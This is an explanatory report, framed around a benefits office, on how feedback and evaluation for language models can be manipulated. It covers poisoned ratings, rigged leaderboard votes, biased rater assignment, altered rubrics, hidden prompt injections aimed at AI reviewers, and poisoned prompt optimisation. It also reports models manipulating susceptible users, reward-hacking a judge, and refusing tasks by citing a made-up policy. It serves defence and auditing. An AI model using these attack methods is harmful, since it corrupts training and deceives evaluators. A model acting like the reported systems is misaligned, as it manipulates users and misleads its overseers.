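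A second experiment planted false financial news, with 240 training runs for each mix of data. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same 1,000 raised it from 32% to 73%. The poisoned share of the data was an eleventh instead of a third, but the final rate was only 12 percentage points lower.

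The training method probably explains much of this. The model went through the data once, in small batches, so extra ordinary ratings added training steps but did not remove any that pushed towards the false claim. The ordinary ratings were also about unrelated subjects. As with the attacks on a single response described earlier, the number of poisoned examples on the topic matters more than their share of the dataset.

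These experiments differ greatly from a real service. A public dataset stood in for the ordinary users, and Zephyr had already trained on it, so the model had little left to learn from those ratings. In a real service, people who know about Apple or the Federal Reserve might downvote a false story about either one. This would protect much less against false claims about an obscure benefit rule that only a few people ask about each month.

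The two-option test also overstates how strong the attack would look to a reader. Even without an attack, the model preferred the false headline about a third of the time. In a 2026 version of the work, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues also let the model answer in its own words. The planted claim then appeared in 11% of answers about the invented animal, compared with 65% in the two-option test, and in 8% of answers about the news, compared with 86.7%. Error rates of 8% to 11% would still be serious in advice on who qualifies for housing support.

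Hilel and colleagues also planted a security flaw in computer code. The model's preference for the insecure version rose from at most 3% to 53%, but 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples (40%) were poisoned, far more than the "few hundred" mentioned in the 2025 paper's discussion of this result.

The 2026 abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the attack works with DPO as well as KTO. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced the attacker's claim 43% of the time when given the attack request. This shows that an attacker could get a newer model to produce answers to upvote, but not that the upvotes would change the model, because the researchers did not retrain GPT-5. They also did not test the training pipeline of any deployed product, and commercial developers may already filter out such requests. The 2025 paper did not test any defences.

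### Honest ratings that reward manipulation

Training on ratings can also go wrong when every user is sincere. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated thousands of conversations in four settings, including one resembling therapy. A model standing in for the users scored each conversation. The top sixteenth received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chat model on those ratings with KTO, then repeated the process.

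Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the trained models learned to manipulate those users into giving approval and to treat the other 98% normally. Selecting the extremes helps explain how so few users could have so much influence. If every conversation with a susceptible user reached the top sixteenth, those conversations would be 2% of the total but 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

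Real users do not rate conversations this systematically, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem can arise than of how often it does. Limiting the number of ratings from each account would not help prevent it, because each susceptible user is a different person giving an honest opinion. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain, on average, only one with a susceptible user, so reviewers have a better chance of finding the problem if they read the highest-rated conversations, especially those with people who are distressed or easily led.

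### What Meta did with its users' ratings

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of user feedback in a large product. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to chat more often and for longer. It trained small models to predict signals such as a thumbs-up, a "love" reaction or a reply within ten minutes, and considered using the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning.

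In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies agreed well with Meta's main reward model, which learned from trained annotators. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made user signals unsuitable for direct optimisation:

- Users often gave no rating to a useful clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions.
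- Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights. This rewarded flattery, as with the withdrawn GPT-4o update.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- The predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

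None of these biases requires a dishonest user, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove them.

Meta instead used the predictions in *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system ranks them, and the developer trains the model on the best one if it scores high enough. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward, and the predicted user signals only helped to rank the answers.

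Ranking limits the effect of a manipulated signal in a single round. If the model writes a false claim in one of every 10,000 drafts, choosing among eight drafts can raise that rate to at most eight in 10,000, however strongly the votes favour the claim. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, although the penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains it. Ranking gives less protection over repeated rounds. If each new model reproduced the chosen answers exactly, three rounds could multiply the claim's frequency by 512, to about 5%. Ranking also fails to protect the model if the attacker's own requests are among the prompts, because the false claim is already common in the answers to those requests.

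Meta's release of version 12 failed, and a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while the one trained on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign of over-optimisation. An attacker who can influence public ratings but not internal annotators might well produce a similar gap, so the benefits office could use the same comparison to look for manipulation.

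Meta also limited any one character to 3% of the conversations selected for training, however popular it was. The published list of key constraints includes no such limit for individual users. Some errors that are acceptable in a product designed to keep people chatting are unacceptable in benefits advice, so even Meta's cautious use of ratings may rely on them too heavily for the office.

### How many votes it takes to rig a leaderboard

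Public leaderboards provide better evidence on dishonest voters. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one before the site reveals the models' names. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models. Votes can also end up in training data, because LMArena offered in its *Leaderboard Policy* (May 2025) to share data with companies that wanted to improve their models.

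Bettors also have money at stake in the ranking. A betting market on whether Mistral AI would have the top-scoring model at the end of 2025 drew $447,000 in trades, according to Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31*.

An attacker must first work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with about 95% accuracy for most models, if the attacker chose suitable prompts. A company promoting its own model would find it even easier, since it could search its logs for the answer. The researchers then added fake votes to a copy of 1.7 million real ones, and voted only when they recognised the target:

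| Change in rank | Fake votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The target appears in only one or two of every hundred contests, so the attacker submits far more prompts than votes. The number of prompts is therefore a better measure of the attacker's effort, and the extra prompts give the operator more activity to examine.

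Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also promote a target model by voting in contests between other models. All the scores are connected, so a vote against a close rival helps the target. With 20,000 fake votes, voting only in the target's contests raised models by an average of 4 places, while voting in every contest raised them by about 10. The second method still gained 5 or 6 places when the target never appeared. The same weakness lets an annotator influence one topic by labelling another.

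The paper's abstract says that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's rank, but most of the targets were in the lower half of the table, where a few points can move a model up several places. The paper also counts every contest as a vote, including those the earlier study would count only as a submitted prompt.

When the top models have close scores, manipulating very few votes may be enough to change which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader in one Chatbot Arena dataset. Their method estimates which votes most affect the gap between two models, removes those votes and recalculates the scores exactly. It takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. It can miss some rankings that would change if a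 few votes were removed, but any change of leader it reports is real.

This means that the data could not support a firm choice between the top two models, and an operator should say so before anyone bets on the result or buys a model because of it. It does not mean that anyone cast those two votes dishonestly, but the method gives reviewers a short list of votes to inspect. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, were noticeably more stable.

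### Detecting rigged votes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack as

(accounts needed × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier

If the site has no protection, the attacker needs one account and the classifier, which cost about $440 in the study. If the site allows 50 prompts per account, moving from second place to first requires 900 accounts. If it also rejects repeated prompts, the attacker may have to train a new classifier for each prompt, which the researchers estimate would cost $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 in all. That estimate is probably too high, because the classifier that Min, Pang and colleagues built also recognised answers to prompts outside its training data, so an attacker would not have to train one for each prompt.

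An operator can also compare each account's votes with those of normal users. The test calculates how probable the account's voting record would be for an honest voter and flags records that are too improbable. It catches attackers who vote at random whenever their target is absent from a contest. An attacker who follows the public ranking in those contests avoids detection.

The operator can respond by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for voters who follow the alterations. Altering the scores more catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate for everyone. At the 1% significance level used in the study, a site with 100,000 honest voters would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

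Min, Pang and colleagues tested three defences in simulation, and attackers could get round each of them:

- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack, in which the attacker abstains whenever the target is absent. An attacker who varies those votes avoids suspension.
- The comparison with normal voters caught some of the cleverer attacks. But when the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
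- Discarding votes that contradicted a model's expected win rate reduced the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7, even with a strict threshold.

The last defence also damages honest data. Suppose model A wins 75% of its contests with model B when all votes are honest. A filter that discards every vote against a favourite with more than a 70% chance of winning would remove all of B's wins, leaving A with a perfect record against B. The filter would most harm new models that are better than their early scores suggest.

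The operator's account of its defences has become less detailed. In May 2025 LMArena listed bot protection, an automatic check on each chat and vote, a daily vote limit for each IP address, the removal of very common prompts, and a delay before publication so that staff could deal with problems. It was also planning optional logins. Arena's April 2026 policy omits this list. The site may still have all these protections, and there are good reasons not to describe them to attackers, but outsiders can't judge them from the policy.

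Under that policy, the operators promise to list a model only when its score is stable, after at least 1,000 votes. The 2025 policy usually required 3,000, with an exception for scores that settled sooner. The minimum matters because new models' scores are the easiest to manipulate. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes against equal opponents, 100 fake wins raise its score by about 32 points on the usual 400-point scale. With 3,000 votes, they raise it by only about 11. The operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker can easily look like an ordinary user. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies can also gain an advantage without fake votes, by testing many variants privately and publishing the best.

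TTS Arena, a similar site for synthetic speech, restricts voting further. According to its *Voting* page, voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old, and a vote changes the public ratings only if the text came unaltered from the site's own collection. Voters can still type their own sentences, but they can't influence the ratings by writing a prompt that makes a model easy to identify.

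### Reward, ranking aid or alarm

The benefits office could use its thumbs-up data as a reward, as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, or only to flag answers for staff to read. Using it as a reward seems a poor choice for advice about entitlements. Claimants can judge whether an answer was clear and polite, but they often can't tell whether it was correct, and some will upvote a wrong answer because it promises them money. An attacker can also skew the reward by voting on a topic that few other people rate.

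Ratings could reasonably help to choose between answers that staff or a reliable rule have already found correct. Someone who manipulates the ratings might then make the assistant wordier or more flattering, but could not easily make it misstate the rules. This protection depends on checking the answers before users vote. If votes choose the answers first and staff check only a sample afterwards, a false answer on a rare topic can still get through.

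The safest option for a new service is to use ratings only to flag answers for review. If answers about shared addresses get a run of thumbs-down, a trained reviewer checks them, and the reviewer's verdicts can enter the reference set. A false alarm then takes some staff time but does not change the model. The office should also look into sudden runs of thumbs-up, because an attacker could use upvotes to hide genuine complaints. It also needs to review a random sample of unrated answers regularly, since people who receive bad advice may not know it.

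If the office does train on ratings, it should limit how many each account can contribute, both in total and on each topic. With a limit of five per account, the 200 poisoned examples in the invented-animal experiment would require 40 accounts. But a limit alone mostly protects popular topics. If an attacker used ten accounts to submit three ratings each on a topic, those 30 ratings would be 1.5% of the total if honest users supplied 2,000, but 60% if they supplied only 20. The office should therefore ignore ratings on a topic until enough independent people have rated it, and should count new accounts that appear together as one person until it has evidence that they belong to different people.

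It also needs a filter for requests that dictate the answer. A simple version excludes a rating from training when the answer mainly repeats text from the user's request. This would also exclude honest ratings of translations and edited letters, but this matters little for a service that explains benefit rules. An attacker could get past the filter by having the model reword the claim.

A stronger check would calculate how likely the current model was to write the rated answer when given only the plain question, without the user's extra instructions. If the answer was common with those instructions but almost impossible without them, the rating is weak evidence of how the assistant should answer other people. Hilel and colleagues tested neither filter, so the office would have to try both on planted examples before relying on them. The office could also avoid much of the problem by following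 TTS Arena's approach and training only on ratings of answers to questions its own staff had chosen.

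## Checking who was asked to judge what

If the benefits office trains only on ratings of questions its own staff chose, outsiders lose most of their influence, but the manager who assigns the rating work keeps theirs. An auditor might check that everybody did their share and every item had the same number of raters. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that a manager can pass this check and still steer the model, even when every rating is honest.

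Their simplest case has two people, Alice and Bob, who each judge one chatbot answer. One answer is about health and the other about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health answer unsafe, and less likely to call a political answer unsafe. At first Alice has the political answer and Bob has the health answer. If they swap, both answers become more likely to be called unsafe. Suppose each of them calls 60% of answers unsafe on their stricter subject and 20% on the other. The swap then raises the expected number of unsafe verdicts from 0.4 to 1.2. Counting the answers per judge or the judges per answer would not reveal the swap, because each person still judges one answer and each answer still has one judge. If Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, checking the make-up of the panels would not reveal it either.

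Liu and colleagues call this *feedback gerrymandering*, after the practice of redrawing voting districts to change who wins without changing anyone's vote.

### The assignment problem

Let m_ip be 1 if person i judges item p, and 0 otherwise. The office fixes each person's workload, r_i, and the number of people on the panel for each item, k_p:

Σ_p m_ip = r_i for every person

Σ_i m_ip = k_p for every item

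The manager uses past judgments to predict ŷ_ip, the rating that person i would give item p, and then picks the assignment that maximises

Σ m_ip ŷ_ip

or minimises it, to push ratings down. The model learns from the average of each panel's real ratings, with no record of who gave them.

In the experiments, each prediction starts from how people in general rate similar content and adds a personal correction. If someone's past ratings of similar items were 0.3 above the general prediction, and the similarity weights of those items add up to 4, the correction is 0.3 × 4/(1 + 4), or 0.24. If the weights add up to only 0.5, the correction is 0.1.

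Sending more work to strict people would be the obvious way to raise ratings, but the fixed workloads prevent it. To see why, split each prediction into the person's general strictness a_i, the item's general tendency to get high ratings b_p, and a remainder e_ip that depends on the combination:

Σ m_ip ŷ_ip = Σ r_i a_i + Σ k_p b_p + Σ m_ip e_ip

The first two sums are the same for every permitted assignment. A strict rater with a workload of 18 adds 18 times their strictness to the total, whatever the manager assigns them. Only the last sum can change, so the manager gains only from raters whose strictness varies with the content.

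This cancellation applies to the total but not to each topic. If a manager gives the strict raters memos about shared addresses and the lenient raters memos about late paperwork, the total stays the same, but the model will learn to score the two topics differently. An auditor therefore has to check each topic as well as the total.

The choice of who judges what can have a large effect when opinion is divided. Liu and colleagues construct an example in which 27 people each rank three options and split 15 to 12 on every pair. Each person compares one pair, so nine people judge each pair. By choosing who compares which pair, the manager can produce any combination of majorities, including a circular one in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Near-unanimous opinion is harder to manipulate, because to get an "unsafe" majority on a panel of three, the manager needs at least two eligible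 people who really think the answer is unsafe.

### Results on chat safety

The experiments were offline simulations in which the researchers selected from judgments people had already given. For chat safety, they used data from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which a large pool of raters judged conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the data, 104 people each judged all 350 conversations, while most annotation projects use three to five raters for each. The simulated manager could therefore pick any three of the 104 for a conversation, and the researchers could look up their judgments.

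The manager saw past judgments on 100 other conversations but not judgments on the current ones. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the selected judgments and counted how many new conversations it flagged as unsafe. They compared this count with the average for six assignments made under the same limits, including quotas by gender or by gender and country, but using random numbers instead of past judgments.

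| Design | People | Training conversations | Judgments per person | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, split 1 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350 conversations, split 2 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 990 conversations, smaller sample | 144 | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990 conversations, larger sample | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

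The 63-point result came from a modest change in the training data for split 1, where steering raised the share of "unsafe" judgments from about 35% to 44%. Many of the model's scores probably lay close to the cut-off, so a small push moved them across it. In split 2 the share rose by a similar amount, from 31% to 38%, but the number of flags hardly changed. When the researchers steered split 2 downwards, the number of flags did not change because the comparison models already called every conversation safe. The average predicted probability of "unsafe" still fell by 10 points, which an auditor who looked only at decisions would have missed.

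Someone falsifying ratings instead would have to flip at least 94 of the 312 judgments to reproduce split 1's steered training data. A single dishonest annotator could not do that in a project where each person supplies three judgments.

Some of the estimates also depend on the choice of comparison assignments. For the larger sample, the estimate was −5.5 points with the two random assignments the researchers first used, with an interval from −17.0 to 3.6. With six different random assignments it was +6.1, and almost all of the change came from the comparison models. In split 1, the two original random assignments produced models that flagged 0% and 31% of conversations, though nobody was steering either. The results for split 1 and the smaller sample are fairly reliable. The split 2 result is borderline because another standard method of calculating the interval gives −1.4 to 11.5.

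### Results on road hazards

In the second dataset, 48 people rated how hazardous 1,356 short road videos looked. In the simulation, each person rated 18 of 288 training videos, and each video was rated by three people. Steering upwards raised the trained model's ratings of new videos by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale (interval 2.43 to 4.85), and steering downwards lowered them by 3.46 points (2.57 to 4.43). The share of videos that the model rated above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering. Using panels of six people reduced the downward effect to 2.5 points but did not reduce the upward effect.

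Checking overall accuracy would not have revealed the downward steering. With panels of six, the model steered downwards had a slightly lower average error than the unsteered models (0.0411 against 0.0418), but it missed 82% of the high-hazard videos, compared with 64% for the unsteered models. The benefits office should therefore measure separately the errors someone might want to cause.

The researchers also used the videos to test the algebra directly. They shuffled which videos each person's past deviations from the general prediction belonged to. This kept each person's general strictness the same but removed the link to content. The gap between the models steered up and those steered down fell from 7.0 points to about zero.

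The gap also grew with the number of past ratings the manager could link to each person, from 2.3 points with 16 ratings to 4.9 with 64 and 7.0 with all 288. Hiding individual histories from whoever assigns the work is an easy precaution, although a manager who knows the staff personally may not need the records.

### Reserved assignments, content quotas and calibration

*Reserved assignments* worked best. A public rule that ignores past judgments sets some of the pairs of person and item, and the manager chooses the rest. On the road videos, reserving half the pairs cut the gap between the two steered models from 7.0 points to 2.8, a reduction of 4.3 (interval 3.5 to 5.1). The gap fell by more than half because the reserved pairs also fill places in workloads and panels, which rules out some of the manager's other choices. With a second image model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5.

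Liu and colleagues calculated how far a manager who knew every current judgment could shift the training data for chat-safety models. In split 1, the manager could make the share of "unsafe" judgments almost anything from 0 to 100%, using the same people, the same conversations and honest answers. Reserving half of the pairs halved this range, and reserving three quarters cut it to 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues did not train any chat-safety models with reserved assignments.

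*Content quotas* fix how many items of each kind a person judges. They should also stop a manager from concentrating strict raters on one topic, if that topic has its own quota. For the road videos, the researchers sorted items into four groups by visual similarity. The gap was 5.0 points with quotas based on these groups and between 6.5 and 7.4 with control quotas based on shuffled groups.

The quotas did not help on chat safety. The gap was slightly larger than under the control quotas in both splits, though both intervals included zero. In split 2, the quotas widened the gap in unsafe flags by 24 percentage points (interval 8 to 39). Quotas work only if the groups match the subjects people disagree about, and grouping by similar wording does not guarantee this. An office worried about shared addresses should make them a separate group.

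*Calibration* adjusts the trained model's scores to fit separately collected judgments, without changing the assignments. For the road videos, adding a constant to each model's scores removed most of the difference in average ratings, but steering still changed the share of high-hazard flags by +5.6 or −3.8 points. Also rescaling the scores left no clear difference in flags.

On the smaller chat-safety sample, a constant adjustment cut the effect of steering from 9.6 points to 0.1, but the steered model then missed 99% of the unsafe conversations. The two 350-conversation splits had no separate judgments for calibration.

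Calibration would help the office less than these figures suggest, because the office investigates the claims at the top of a list, and adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number never changes their order. For a reward model, where only the differences between scores matter, adding a constant has no effect.

### Auditing the assignments

Courts have had this problem for longer. According to Wiggin's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections*, scholars have shown that Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of a US appeals court in the 1960s, arranged for at least two liberal judges to sit on each panel so that the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings would take effect.

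Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested whether modern panels are random. They collected more than 10,000 three-judge panels from 12 courts over five years. They then simulated random panels 100,000 times, matching each judge's chance of selection to their real share of sittings, and counted the Republican appointees on each panel. Several courts' real panels differed significantly from the simulated ones, and they put the odds that chance alone explained the overall pattern at roughly 3%. They saw no reason to suspect bad motives, since holidays, conflicts of interest and the spacing of sittings all make panels less random.

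The benefits office can run a similar audit if it keeps these records:

- every item, with its topic and the date it became available
- who was eligible and available to judge it on that date, and any later change to the eligibility rules
- who or what made each assignment, under which version of the rule, and with which random seed
- every swap, refusal and replacement
- which past judgments the person or program making the assignments could see

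If a program made the assignments at random, the auditor can rerun it with the recorded seed, and any difference points to a later change. Otherwise the auditor needs comparison assignments with the same workloads and panel sizes. The auditor can generate these by repeating the Alice and Bob swap many times on randomly chosen pairs of people and items. This can be slow when few of the possible swaps are valid. In a well-known table of finch species and islands, only about 3% are, according to *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019).

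The faster "curveball" method picks two people, pools the items that only one of them has, and deals these out again at random so that each person keeps the same number. After enough of these trades, every valid assignment is equally likely, a result that *fastball* (2021) cites as proven. The auditor can preserve demographic quotas by trading only between people in the same group. *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (2017) also covers tables with forbidden pairs, such as a rater who knows the claimant. But if many pairs are forbidden, simple trades may not reach every valid assignment.

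The auditor can use judgments made before the assignment to predict how each person would rate each item, as a manipulator would, and add up the predictions for the pairs that the manager chose. Predictions are necessary because nobody knows what people would have said about items they never saw. Suppose the total is 331 for 900 ratings, while 999 random assignments give totals between 290 and 318. If the manager had assigned the pairs at random, a total that high would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The auditor should repeat the calculation for each topic where somebody stands to gain, and set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of topics. No training is necessary, so thousands of comparisons take little computation.

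Reserved assignments allow a second check, which uses real ratings instead of predictions. The auditor adjusts for each rater's general strictness, then subtracts each item's average reserved rating from its average rating by people the manager chose. The differences should average out near zero, and a persistent gap on one topic suggests steering. Liu and colleagues did not test this check, so the office should first try it on assignments that it has steered deliberately. If the auditor also retrains the model on new ratings from random panels, one or two panels per item are not enough, because the random assignments differed so much in the chat-safety experiment.

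An unusual total can have an innocent cause. In *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling*, Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba (2026) use models of annotators to choose who gets which task, with the aim of improving label quality. Assigning tasks this way could produce the same statistical pattern, so the office should write down the purpose of any such assignment rule before using it. Part-time staff may also see more of whichever claims arrive on the days they work, so the auditor should swap items only within the same day or week.

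A normal total does not rule out manipulation by the manager either. The manager may know something about a colleague that is missing from the prediction, and every comparison assignment uses the existing pool of raters and eligibility rules. A manager can therefore declare the lenient raters ineligible for fraud memos, assign the remaining people at random, and pass both checks.

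## Malicious instructions, scoring rules and reward functions

Someone who writes the scoring rule can manipulate the feedback even if the raters agree with one another, whereas a manager who steers assignments needs raters who already disagree. Suppose staff at the benefits office prefer a cautious memo to a confident one in 80% of comparisons, and someone adds a line to the scoring rule telling them to mark down memos that leave the next step open. If that line changes the verdict in 40% of the pairs that the cautious memo used to win, its share of wins falls from 80% to 48%, and the reward model starts to score confident memos slightly higher. A dishonest annotator would have to flip 3,200 labels over the next 10,000 comparisons to get the same result.

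Checks on individual labels won't catch an altered rule, because the raters are following it correctly, and a trusted judge who re-labels a sample under the same rule will agree with them. The reference set helps only if its labels were made under an earlier, approved version of the rule, or by people who judged directly whether the visit was worth making.

### Instructions for annotators

OpenAI researchers have acknowledged that they write the instructions their annotators follow. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats such annotators as extending the designers' preferences to more cases. In Constitutional AI, designers similarly choose a list of principles, which a language model uses to judge answers.

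Letting more people write the principles spreads this power but also creates another opportunity for manipulation. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes that citizens and developers draft the principles together, warns that a group could hijack the process to push harmful values or deliberately make the text unclear. An unclear principle leaves more for the judge model to interpret, which gives more influence to whoever chooses that model, even though the wording looks harmless.

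*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how much the choice of instructions can change the results when a language model labels the data. The researchers took hypotheses for which there was no true difference between groups and had various models label the data using various prompts. In 94.4% of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Someone who wants a particular result can therefore try several reasonable-looking instructions and keep the one that produces it. The study recommends registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of every registered combination. For the benefits office, this means fixing the wording before anyone sees which labels it produces.

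Human annotators may resist a bad instruction more than a model does, because some will ask why the rule changed. The office should keep a record of those questions, since they could be the earliest evidence of a problem.

### Rubrics that pass their tests

An AI judge's written scoring rule is usually called a rubric. Developers normally check an edited rubric by measuring how often the judge agrees with human labels on a benchmark, a standard test set. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested whether an edit could pass this check and still make the judge less reliable on other data. Their simulated attacker could change only the rubric's text and had small samples of labelled comparisons from the benchmark and from a second dataset, the target. A program proposed rewrites, kept those that did at least as well as the original on held-back benchmark data,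 and chose the one that made the judge agree least with human labels on the target data.

The table shows the judge's agreement with human labels on data the search had not used. The last column shows the drop on the target data that remained when an edit also had to pass a second benchmark.

| Test | Benchmark, before and after | Target data, before and after | Drop left with a second benchmark |
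|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 4.3 points |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 2.5 points |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 points |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 4.8 points |

In the third row, the judge improved on the benchmark but became barely better than chance on the target data, and the second benchmark made no difference.

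Reading the rubrics would not have helped much either, because AI evaluators consistently preferred the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons, and humans favoured them too. Two of the edits show how a harmful change could pass for a sensible priority. One rewarded brevity, so the judge chose bare answers to technical questions that needed a short explanation. The other treated not engaging as the safest response, so the judge favoured refusals of harmless requests.

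The rubric in the third row, written for a Qwen model, also cut a Gemma model's accuracy on the target data from 82% to 61% and a DeepSeek model's from 73% to 54%. Because the rubric misleads all the judges in the same direction, a majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points in any of the four tests.

The damage carried over to models trained on the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO under the original and edited rubrics and had another model compare the answers. On the target data, the model trained under the edited rubric won only 40% to 42% of comparisons. It also did worse on the benchmarks that the judge had passed, winning 34% of comparisons on the harmlessness benchmark and 24% when the training data combined both sources.

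Edits made without malice can also cause some of this harm. Rubrics that a program generated without using any results lowered accuracy on the first target dataset from 61.9% to 57.2%. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore a good reason to reject the edit but weak evidence that its author was malicious.

### Text that addresses the judge

People who can't edit the rubric may still be able to influence the judge through the material it reads. In *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions to a language model inside a document that the model is supposed to assess. At the benefits office, a claimant's letter could contain an instruction to the automatic judge, which would read it in any memo that quoted that part of the letter.

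The best measurements come from academic peer review, where some authors have hidden such instructions in their papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. They altered the font so that human readers saw an ordinary notice where software extracted the instruction. Of the papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, between 67% and 71% rose to 8 or more with the hidden instruction when the reviewer was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5.4.

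These percentages exclude papers that a model already rated highly. Gemini-3-Flash was a poor filter even without hidden text, because it gave 8 or more to about 87% of the papers sampled from one conference, even though roughly a quarter of the sample had been rejected.

GPT-5.4's result also offers limited reassurance because Li and colleagues used only one instruction in the main test. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) compared four wordings on several models. The wording that worked best on Gemini-2.5-Pro raised its ratings by 1.91 points on average but GPT-5's by only 0.20, while a different wording raised GPT-5's by 1.24. An office that tests its judge with a single instruction could easily pick one that fails when others would work.

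Li and colleagues did not test defences. The office could check for the altered font by running text recognition on an image of each page and comparing the result with the text its software extracts. When the scoring rule doesn't depend on quotations from claimants, the office could also remove them from a memo before the judge sees it.

A model can learn to write judge-directed text during training, without anyone attacking the system. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model against an AI judge for 1,100 steps. When asked for a short essay, the trained model refused and cited a platform policy it had made up. This strategy earned high scores from the stronger judge used as the study's standard, and the model also did well on a widely used public benchmark. An auditor who finds judge-directed text in a model's output should therefore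 consider reward hacking before looking for an attacker.

Developers can look for such weaknesses before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes giving a judge a fixed list of suspicious answers and recording how often it accepts each type. The researchers ran the judge with exactly the settings that training would use, because a different template or cut-off could change the result. The danger depends on how often the model would stumble on the loophole:

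rewarded attempts per step = responses per step × share using the loophole × share the judge accepts

If each training step samples 250 responses and 4% of them use a loophole that works 10% of the time, the loophole earns one reward per step. Over 300 steps it earns 300 rewards, about the number at which a model had learned to exploit a judge built for the experiment. A rare loophole can therefore matter in a long training run even if the judge usually rejects it.

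### Systems that rewrite their own prompts

Some developers use a separate language model (the optimiser) to improve an assistant's *system prompt*, the standing instructions the assistant reads before every conversation. The assistant answers a batch of requests, a scoring program rates the answers, and the optimiser rewrites the prompt to raise the ratings. No model weights change, so checks on training data would miss an attack on this process.

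In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran such a system for 50 rounds on requests for harmful help. At the start, the assistant gave harmful answers to 7% or 8% of the test requests. The table shows the highest level that share rose to.

| What the optimiser received | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, honest helpfulness scores | −2 |
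| Harmful requests, honest correctness scores | 18 |
| Fake scores inside the requests, helpfulness scores | 23 |
| The same, but with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless collection | 10 |
| Fake scores inside the requests, correctness scores | 48 |
| Harmfulness scores in place of the helpfulness scores | 48 |
| Fake scores inside the requests, with each request's boundaries marked | 7 |

Harmful requests alone had no effect under the helpfulness score, because the optimiser responded by making the prompt more cautious. The correctness score did not produce this caution, so a developer who switched from the helpfulness score to the correctness score would have made the system less safe even without an attacker.

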